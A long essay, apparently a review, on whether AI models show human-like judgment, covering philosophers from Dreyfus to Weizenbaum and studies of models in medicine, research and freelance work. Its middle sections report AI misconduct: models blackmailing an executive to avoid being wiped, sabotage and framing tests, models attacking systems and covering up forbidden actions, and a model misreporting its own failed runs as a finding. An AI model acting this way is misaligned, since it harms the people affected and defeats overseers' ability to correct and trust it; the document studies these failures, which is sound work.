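Dreyfus (1992) pointed out that an intelligent network must extend what it has learned to new inputs of the same type, and asked what makes two inputs the same type. He told a story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well even on photographs it hadn't trained on, but failed on a new batch. The photographers had taken the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates the problem, because in one sense the network had generalised perfectly well, using a similarity that the army didn't care about.

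Dreyfus thought people agree about what is similar because they have similar bodies and lives. His argument comes to this:

1. To generalise as people do, a system must find the same things similar and relevant.
2. What people find similar and relevant depends on their bodies, their needs and the way they live.
3. A system without these won't come to find the same things similar and relevant.
4. So it won't generalise as people do.

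In 2007 Dreyfus illustrated the second premise with a classroom. People in the room ignore the windows until it gets too warm, and then they feel drawn to open them. He admired a model of the brain by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which a smell's significance depends on the animal's past experience with it. But he thought that even this model couldn't act intelligently in the human world without a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he saw no chance of programmers adding one.

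The third premise had some support at the time. NETtalk, an early neural network, learned to read English aloud well enough for native speakers to follow easily. Researchers trained it several times from different random weights and found no internal features that appeared every time. Dreyfus cited this as evidence that a skill doesn't require a theory. It also suggests that the right answers alone don't determine what a network treats as similar, which leaves little reason to expect it to see the same similarities people do.

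### Getting human similarities second-hand

For a wide range of subjects, the third premise now looks false. A language model has never felt too warm, but it will suggest opening a window when asked about a stuffy classroom. CORE-100 provides better evidence, because some of its pairs, such as the couch and the lamp, depend on what a human body can do. The best model did about as well as people on the benchmark as a whole, far better than Dreyfus's argument would suggest.

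In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother said that a network would need a humanlike body if it learned from its own experience, rather than from a trainer who chooses the associations. That claim may not apply to language models, because they learn from text by millions of people, who are in a way their trainers. But Dreyfus also doubted that a network would extend its examples to new cases as people do, and language models do this constantly.

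In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs accept that models now do many things Dreyfus thought impossible, and explain why this doesn't require a humanlike mind. People's experience shapes how they use words, and the training text records part of that use. A model can therefore learn the patterns that human sense-making leaves in language without making sense of anything itself. They compare language to a glove that living hands have shaped, and a model to a machine that moves the empty glove.

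They tested this by giving GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic. It answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer could easily pass for a person's, though it is so vague that thousands of people could have given it.

On this account, human lives determine what people find similar, as Dreyfus argued, but contrary to his view, a system can learn these similarities without living such a life. Someone blind from birth can also learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue.

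### What this predicts for new situations

Durt and colleagues think that models can do more than repeat what they have read. They compare a model's output to a collage, which arranges old pieces into something that may be new. They expect some collages to be insightful and others to be clichés or plausible falsehoods. That seems true, but it makes the account hard to test, because a success in a new situation counts as a good collage and a failure counts as a bad one.

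A narrower, testable version would be that models do well when a new situation combines familiar pieces, however oddly, but fall back on clichés when the situation changes what people want or need in a way that nobody has written about. The car wash mistake partly fits, since "it's close, so walk" is a cliché, although the need to bring the car is hardly new. The altered Monty Hall puzzles fit better. ChatGPT coped with the droppings, which only add a familiar fact about goats, but all the models failed on the apocalypse, which changes what the contestant wants. Even this fit is uncertain, because survivors of a disaster value food over cars in plenty of fiction.

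The pandemic would make a cleaner test. Within a few weeks in 2020, door handles and choir practice became important in a new way. Researchers could train a model only on text from before then, tell it how the virus spreads, and later ask it to help organise a choir's week. If the model gets its sense of what matters entirely from old patterns, it should tend to plan an ordinary rehearsal. Some real choirs did that too, so the model should be compared with people who had the same facts.

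The account also explains less about current models than about GPT-3. Developers now train models partly by rewarding them when their code runs or their mathematics is correct, and what the models learn this way doesn't come from patterns in human writing. Dreyfus himself thought Freeman's model would need to learn from rewards, for example to work out how a rabbit should move to reach a carrot. But a rabbit wants the carrot because it is hungry, whereas a model's developers decide what to reward.

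### Whether training can stand in for caring

The philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that only a being that cares who it is can care about things like guilt, achievement and death, and that a reader who doesn't care about them can't understand a story. Applied to judgment, his argument is short:

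1. Good judgment requires caring how things turn out.
2. Computers don't care how anything turns out.
3. So computers don't have good judgment.

The first premise is plausible as a claim about ability, because caring helps people notice things they weren't told to look for. A babysitter who cares about a child will notice a saucepan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, even if the parents never mentioned saucepans. If this is what caring contributes, a machine could do without it as long as something else made it attend to the same things. Training might do that, but the important question is whether its effects carry over to situations unlike the training examples, since instructions can cover the situations people expect.

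Anthropic tries to train such concern into its models. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to them. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. Durt and colleagues would presumably reply that the model has only the outward pattern of those concepts.

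Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well trained values carry over. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it has a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In the best-known one, the model is acting as an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it, and also that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other tests offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved:

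| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the unethical option | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, first-draft answers | 19% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, revised answers | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation made surprisingly little difference. Examples in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked much better, with about a tenth as much text. But they worked only after Claude had rewritten the answers to fit the constitution more closely, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter a great deal.

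The researchers also ran an automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the audit results. The model trained on advice did best overall on the audit, which is fairly good evidence that it learned something more general than a habit of refusing blackmail.

These results also complicate Haugeland's argument. When models chose blackmail, they often wrote that a shutdown would keep them from achieving their assigned goal, such as serving American interests. They behaved as if a great deal was at stake, so giving a machine needs of its own might make its decisions worse. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that human intelligence includes judging which objectives matter as well as pursuing them efficiently. This kind of judgment is closer to what the models lacked.

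There are several reasons to doubt that the training produced a good substitute for caring. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A person's concern for others doesn't normally depend on the person's own name. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs greatly reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 percent, but it was still 19 percent. Models with this kind of training also gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, and the gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have partly learned about a character without fully taking on its values.

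The tests also measure whether a model refrains from something plainly wrong, such as blackmail. The babysitter shows her concern by noticing things like the saucepan, and a model that passed every blackmail test could still fail to mention it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the study covered only failures that existing benchmarks could measure, and a model's lack of concern for the outcome is most dangerous where nobody has thought to measure it.

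Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's account doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some didn't. But their experiments used smaller models from 2025, while Lindsey describes what happened as models became more capable and did more on their own.

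So trained concern can serve some of the functions of caring, even in situations quite unlike the training, but nobody can yet predict where it will fail. Haugeland's objection, read as a claim about ability, is at most apparently defeated.

### Whether a perfect record would be enough

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgment" for something more demanding:

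1. Judgment requires commitment to the world, which means caring whether one's picture of it is true and answering to the facts when it isn't.
2. Today's machines process representations, but only the people who use them care whether the representations are true.
3. So today's machines reckon, and don't judge.

Smith thought neural networks were a real advance on symbolic AI, because they can capture much finer detail. He also didn't claim that no machine could ever judge.

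Part of this is about ability. One would expect a system that isn't committed to the world to do badly at noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Agents do correct many of their mistakes, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and rewriting the code. Smith could reply that such an agent is guided by the error message and not by the facts. The difference matters when an agent can make a failed check disappear by editing the check, which a programmer who cares whether the software works won't do. The cover-ups that Lindsey mentions seem to support Smith, but not very strongly, because people cover things up too and Smith didn't doubt that people can judge.

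Even if models stopped doing this and built up a flawless record, a critic could still say that they were only reckoning. No test score could refute this, because the critic has already granted all the scores. Test scores also couldn't refute Haugeland's premise that computers don't care. Asking the model doesn't help. When Google's LaMDA model told an engineer that it had a deep fear of being turned off, he concluded that it was sentient. Durt and colleagues point out that frightened computers are an old cliché, as with HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a model trained on human writing would be likely to say this whether or not it was true.

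How much this matters depends on what we want the word "judgment" for. If it means deciding well in cases the rules don't cover, a machine could have judgment without caring about the outcome. The best reason for Smith's stricter meaning, which requires commitment to the world, is that this commitment might be what makes a decision-maker trustworthy in untested cases. But that is a prediction about behaviour, and a long run of good decisions in surprising cases by a machine without the commitment would count against it. Without that prediction, the stricter meaning may still matter for whether a machine deserves praise or blame, but it gives no reason to expect bad decisions.

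### Decisions that people shouldn't hand over

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Durt and colleagues recall that he was surprised it could keep up an illusion of understanding "with so little machinery". He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy.

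In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described how John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought this missed the point. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. His argument is roughly this:

1. Only someone who shares human concerns should make certain decisions about people, such as a judge's or a therapist's.
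2. A computer can't share those concerns, because it hasn't lived a human life.
3. So people shouldn't give it those decisions, even if it would make them well.

The success of learned models does not affect this argument. A model can learn how people write about grief or prison without sharing their concerns, and the first premise is a moral claim. One can defend that premise by saying that a defendant is entitled to a judge who knows what it is like to lose a year of life.

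One can also attack the first premise because acting on it may harm people. If a machine would jail fewer people without any increase in crime, as the study of bail in New York suggested, then insisting on human judges because they share our concerns means that some people go to jail only because of that premise. Test scores can show how much harm this would do, though not whether the premise is true. The harm was easy to ignore in 1976, when no computer could do the job.

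Weizenbaum also feared that officials would use large programs, which were already too complicated for anyone to understand, to avoid responsibility for what they did. The factual part of this worry is whether anyone can give the person affected the real reasons for a decision, which may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

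A common answer is to have a person approve each decision and take responsibility for it. This works if the person has the time and knowledge to disagree. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without being able to check them can take the blame for a bad one but can't explain it to the person it harmed.

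## Evidence from medicine and open-ended professional work

Language models were passing medical licensing exams by 2023, so a lack of medical knowledge is no longer the main worry about them. A good doctor also notices what matters about a particular patient and explains advice so that the patient understands it, and someone who knows every textbook can still fail at both. Medicine is useful for testing whether models fail in these ways because researchers can compare them with professionals who make the same decisions every day.

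### Comparisons with doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, with two experienced physicians on nearly 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. They added this experiment in 2025 to their paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The model and the physicians listed likely diagnoses using only what the patient's record contained at the time, and other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. For patients who had just arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close to it about two thirds of the time, while each physician did so roughly half the time. By the time the hospital admitted a patient, the record was much fuller and the gap had narrowed.

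This is good evidence that a model can diagnose from a record at least as well as experienced doctors. The comparison was fair, since the doctors worked from the same notes, but it left out part of their normal work, which is picking out the relevant facts about a patient. A nurse who notes that a patient's chest pain began after a long flight, for example, has already picked out the fact that suggests a blood clot.

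The paper also tested management decisions, such as which test to order next or whether to stop a treatment. On five cases, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89 percent, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4 and 34 percent for doctors using their normal reference sources. Doctors are unlikely to get two thirds of these decisions wrong, so the marking probably explains part of the gap. Graders gave points for items on a list that experts had drawn up, and a model that writes a long answer will mention more of them than a doctor who writes down only the next step.

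Results with real patients are more modest. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments, while a physician watched and could step in. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90 percent of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found them about as appropriate and safe as the doctors' plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. Whether a plan is practical often depends on unstated facts, such as whether the patient can take time off work for a scan, so one would expect a model that misses hidden constraints to do worse here. But the doctors had also examined the patients, which may account for some of the difference.

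A much larger study took place in Nairobi, where Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an assistant based on GPT-4o. It ran in the background, read the notes as the clinician wrote them, and raised an alert if it found a likely mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better.

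The Nairobi assistant spotted problems that no clinician had asked it about. This resembles the ability that the car wash question tests, except that the assistant's only job was to look for mistakes, so its instructions already implied that there might be some to find.

### How much a new fact should matter

Medical schools use the script concordance test to assess judgment under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that one of the patient's legs is swollen.

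These questions have no single right answer. A panel of experts answers them first, and a candidate's credit depends on how many of the experts agree:

credit = experts who chose the candidate's answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose nine of 15 experts say +1, three say +2 and three say 0. A candidate who says +1 gets full credit, one who says +2 or 0 gets a third of a point, and one who says −1 gets nothing.

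In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025), McCoy, Swamy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models and compared them with more than a thousand medical students and several hundred qualified doctors who had taken the same tests. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9 percent. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. They also chose −2 and +2 too often.

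That last finding suggests that the models often got the direction of a fact's effect right but exaggerated its size. In the example above, a model that answered +2 would have correctly linked a swollen leg to a clot and still lost two thirds of a point. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that the model that did so well at diagnosis was no better than GPT-4 at estimating probabilities.

The models' low scores may be partly due to how they used the scale. Experts seldom choose the extremes, so a candidate could gain points by avoiding them without knowing any more medicine. A model might therefore improve a lot after seeing a few examples of how experts use the numbers, which would mean its original score was a poor measure of its judgment. The fault would be more serious if the model still overreacted to weak evidence after seeing the examples, because a doctor who does that will order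 a lot of unnecessary treatment.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models use shortcuts to answer ordinary exam questions. They replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that had worked out the original answer should reject the remaining options, while a model that relies on recognising a familiar answer will tend to pick the next most familiar one.

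All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 lost 38. The experiment had no human comparison, and people also find such questions harder, because rejecting every option takes more confidence than picking the best one. But a loss of 38 points is hard to explain that way. DeepSeek-R1's smaller loss is encouraging for newer models, nearly all of which reason before answering.

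### When patients consult a model

A model that gives doctors good answers may still be of little use to patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of someone with a medical problem and had to decide what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

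Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants who had consulted a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

A relevant condition came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, mostly because participants left out symptoms the models needed. Even when the condition did come up, participants often didn't pick it out from the other suggestions. The models therefore had the knowledge, and much of the failure was in communication. But a doctor whose patient forgets to mention a stiff neck is expected to ask about it, so the lack of such a question from a model is also a failure to notice what matters. In one pair of conversations, two people described much the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was advised to go to hospital and the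 other to lie down in a dark room.

The models were weaker at judging urgency. Working alone with the full description, they recommended the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time, so poor communication can't explain that score. Participants who consulted the models chose the right level less than 44.2 percent of the time.

ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, had a similar weakness. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and tested the system on 16 versions of each. In 52 percent of the emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough. The system recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it sometimes told people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In one asthma case, it identified early signs that the patient's breathing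 was failing but still recommended waiting.

In the asthma case, the system mentioned the decisive fact but gave it too little weight, so the error did not come from missing knowledge or from overlooking the fact. The models in the car wash experiments made a similar mistake when they let a short distance outweigh the need to bring the car. The system was also much more likely to recommend less urgent care in borderline cases if the scenario included a friend or relative who thought the symptoms were nothing serious.

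The 52 percent figure is rough because it comes from many versions of a small number of emergencies, so one or two scenarios that the system always got wrong could raise it considerably. Most of the models in these medical studies are at least a year old, and the models of late 2026 are probably better. But their greater knowledge would help little when patients leave out information, unless the models also ask more questions.

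### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Experts can usually agree afterwards on the answer to a medical question, but much professional work has no such answer, and someone has to judge whether a report or a design is good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how six leading models did in October on five kinds of task, including planning research and designing graphics. Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, meeting 65 percent of those standards on average.

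That doesn't mean the models could do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it, and the standards the models met may have been the easier ones. The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment.

In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

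GPT-6 Astra had chosen the token limit itself, and it very probably knew that a model which runs out of tokens may return nothing. If asked directly why so many runs were blank, it would probably have suggested the limit as a cause. But it didn't use what it knew, much like Dennett's robot R1, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon and failed to use that fact. The explosion exposed R1's mistake, whereas the mistake in the experiment produced something that looked like a result, and a person had to recognise the error.

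Another mistake may involve tacit knowledge. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Learned models are supposed to be good at learning from examples, but Fable 5.1 had to learn from those in a single request, without the repeated adjustment of its weights that happens in training. It may also have picked up what the graphics looked like but not what they left out, since a finished chart doesn't show what its designer decided to omit.

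Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. Even the two in the title fell short, though they lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

The models are still improving. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered is sensible, but the average score will then rise more slowly than the models improve.

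### Faults that a model can fix but doesn't notice

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found the same pattern in larger projects. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable 5.2 read Auden's published scholarship and built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors.

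But the first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog". After he complained, Fable 5.2 made a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

Mollick wonders whether this was bad taste, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. His request said the course should be fun, so the version with tests seems like a plain mistake. The game is harder to classify because some people would enjoy it and a human designer might also have needed two or three attempts, though the designer would probably have shown him a sketch first.

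Mollick's business experiment went better. He asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before launching the newsletter, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. A plausible business plan is also much easier to judge than a business, and Fable 5.2 estimated the chance of success at only 20 to 40 percent.

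### Choosing between research proposals

Research judgment is particularly hard to evaluate because it can take years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, working alone at first, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

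The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60 percent of the time. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who took part in a different discussion, and the two agreed 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on a model's score is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing, and the differences between models mean very little.

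In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader reasonably objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models couldn't. Before these discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The creator also argued that a model that reasons before answering can weigh both sides by itself, and reported that Fable 5 improved with more time to think, though other models didn't.

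So the 77 percent shouldn't be read as one expert's ability to assess a proposal. The discussions also settled some disagreements that had nothing to do with judgment, such as when someone had misread a proposal. Another reader estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal. After a week's thought, an expert might disagree with both the label and the models.

The models' pattern of mistakes is the clearest sign of a real weakness. Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, and did worse on pairs that answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on those pairs the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. A proposal can answer its question perfectly and still waste a year, for instance because the experiment would give the same result whether or not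 the theory was true.

Other leading models did no better than Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests doesn't seem to mean that a model will agree with experienced researchers about which proposals are worth pursuing.

### Other tests of research taste

Other studies disagree about where models fall short in research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

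When models' ideas don't match what people did, the models might have seen opportunities that everyone else missed. *IdeaTaste* checked for this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, so most of them were probably just weaker ideas. Compared with the published papers, the models' proposals fell furthest behind on expected success and least behind on presentation, which could mislead anyone who has to choose between proposals quickly. Hong and colleagues noticed something similar at Epoch, where models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

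Political science seems to give the opposite result. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. They also mention analyses in which models' taste in experimental research now exceeds a human expert baseline. The *TasteVal* benchmark (2026) compares models with experts on this kind of taste.

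These results may conflict less than they appear to, because "experimental design" may refer to an easier task in Hall and Myers's study than in *IdeaTaste*. Improving a study whose question someone else has chosen is a fairly well-defined task with known standards, such as having a suitable comparison group, while working out from scratch what to try in a new field is not. It would also help to know whether the models' designs would succeed if carried out, because a design can meet all the standards and still fail for a reason that only someone who knows the data would foresee.

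Scores on *TasteVal* should be treated with some caution. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads the benchmark, but mentions criticism of the benchmark's design and the possibility that information about the answers has leaked. Mowshowitz says the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's view, though he reports that most user feedback has also been negative.

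### Freelance projects

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each has a client's brief and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to Claude Fable 5:

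| | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

In less than a year, the best agent went from matching the professional on six projects to matching them on about 38.

Some of the gains came from better tools around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a budget of $50 or $150 per project, up to 24 hours, and a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center added the critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic improved the results, which suggests that the models were able to find and fix some of the faults they had overlooked while doing the work, as Fable 5.2 did when Mollick complained. A company that uses agents can set up a critic too, so the gains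 are real, but they are weaker evidence of what a model notices without one.

The remaining failures can be hard to see. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape, which someone would discover only by opening the 3D file.

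The Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with them about earlier models. The judge's estimates of the automation rate were 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent for Opus 4.8, compared with 6.3 and 8.3 percent from the human evaluators. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its standard was accurate only for the work it had been adjusted on. It passed work from newer models that looked acceptable but wasn't good enough to use.

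How long a project takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for models. In software, models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, but on these projects their success rate didn't fall as the human working time increased. In the summer, models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So we can't infer from an agent's ability to do a day of programming that it can do an hour of something else.

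### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They say most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, on which AI has progressed rapidly. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results.

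One reason to expect such a gap is that developers can automatically reward a model millions of times for code that runs or proofs that are correct. To judge research proposals, they need either experts, who are slow and often disagree, or an AI judge, which may reward work that only looks good. The same training could therefore make a model much better at mathematics but only slightly better at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* found that some models that were among the best on general tests of agents did little better than guessing at choosing between proposals, which fits this explanation fairly well.

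The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence on the other side. Its tasks, such as making an advertisement or redesigning a ring, are open-ended by most people's standards, and no program can check the results, as the failure of the AI judge shows. Yet the best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year, which would be strange if the gap were growing everywhere. According to analyses that Hall and Myers mention, models' ability to direct their own research has also doubled every three months since December 2025.

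Part of the disagreement is about what "growing" means. Models often score near 100 percent on benchmarks of checkable tasks, so almost any progress on open-ended work will appear to close the gap. But checkable tasks have also become far harder. In mathematics, models have moved on to extremely complex problems that nobody had solved. Measured by the hardest thing a model can do, the gap may well have widened while the scores moved closer together.

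The two sides also have different work in mind. A freelance project comes with a brief, input files and a client who can say what is wrong with the result. A research agenda has none of these, and its worst faults may stay hidden for years. The evidence fits the view that models are improving quickly where someone can recognise a good result when they see it, and slowly or not at all where nobody can. That would make Kapoor and colleagues right about research but wrong about much of the other work that people call open-ended. This conclusion is tentative because *TASTE* is small, the reviewers who rejected the papers judged only a few agents, and Epoch's tasks include both kinds of work.

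## How to test for judgment where errors are costly

Choosing a system by its average accuracy can mean choosing one that misses every dangerous case. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain after a heavy meal, and 950 have indigestion while 50 are having a heart attack. One system relies on the meal and answers "indigestion" every time, so it is right in 95 percent of cases but misses all 50 heart attacks. Another is right for 92 percent of the patients in each group, so it catches 46 of the heart attacks but raises 76 false alarms.

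Whether the system with the lower score is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed atypical case does k units, the first system does 50k units of harm and the second does 76 + 4k, so the second is better when k is above about 1.65. A missed heart attack is surely much more than 1.65 times as harmful as an unnecessary heart test. For sorting email, k might be 1, and following the usual cue would be the sensible choice.

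Testers can report accuracy on typical and atypical cases separately, but they often don't know in advance which cases are atypical. They also need other ways to find out whether a system relies on the usual cue.

### Changing one decisive fact

If a feverish child has a rash that doesn't fade when someone presses a glass against it, the child may have a life-threatening infection and needs a doctor at once. If the rash does fade, the case is usually less urgent. A tester can write two descriptions that differ only in whether the rash fades. As with the pairs in CORE-100, neither a shortcut nor a policy of always choosing the more cautious answer will get both right.

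Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended this method for language tests in general. In one item, a story describes a man as an alcoholic, so he probably drinks every other night. In the edited story, he has very healthy habits, so he probably doesn't. They edited items from ten existing tests, and models' scores fell by up to 25 percent. They advise experts to write the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the test becomes a collection of that model's weaknesses. They warn that the method can reveal a failure but can't confirm a success, since nobody can write every variation on a case.

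*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an original case and a copy that differs only in the findings that pointed to the correct disease, which now point to its closest rival. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 percent of the original cases correctly, but it diagnosed both cases correctly in only 15.8 percent of pairs. When it was right about the original, it gave the altered case the same diagnosis 52 percent of the time.

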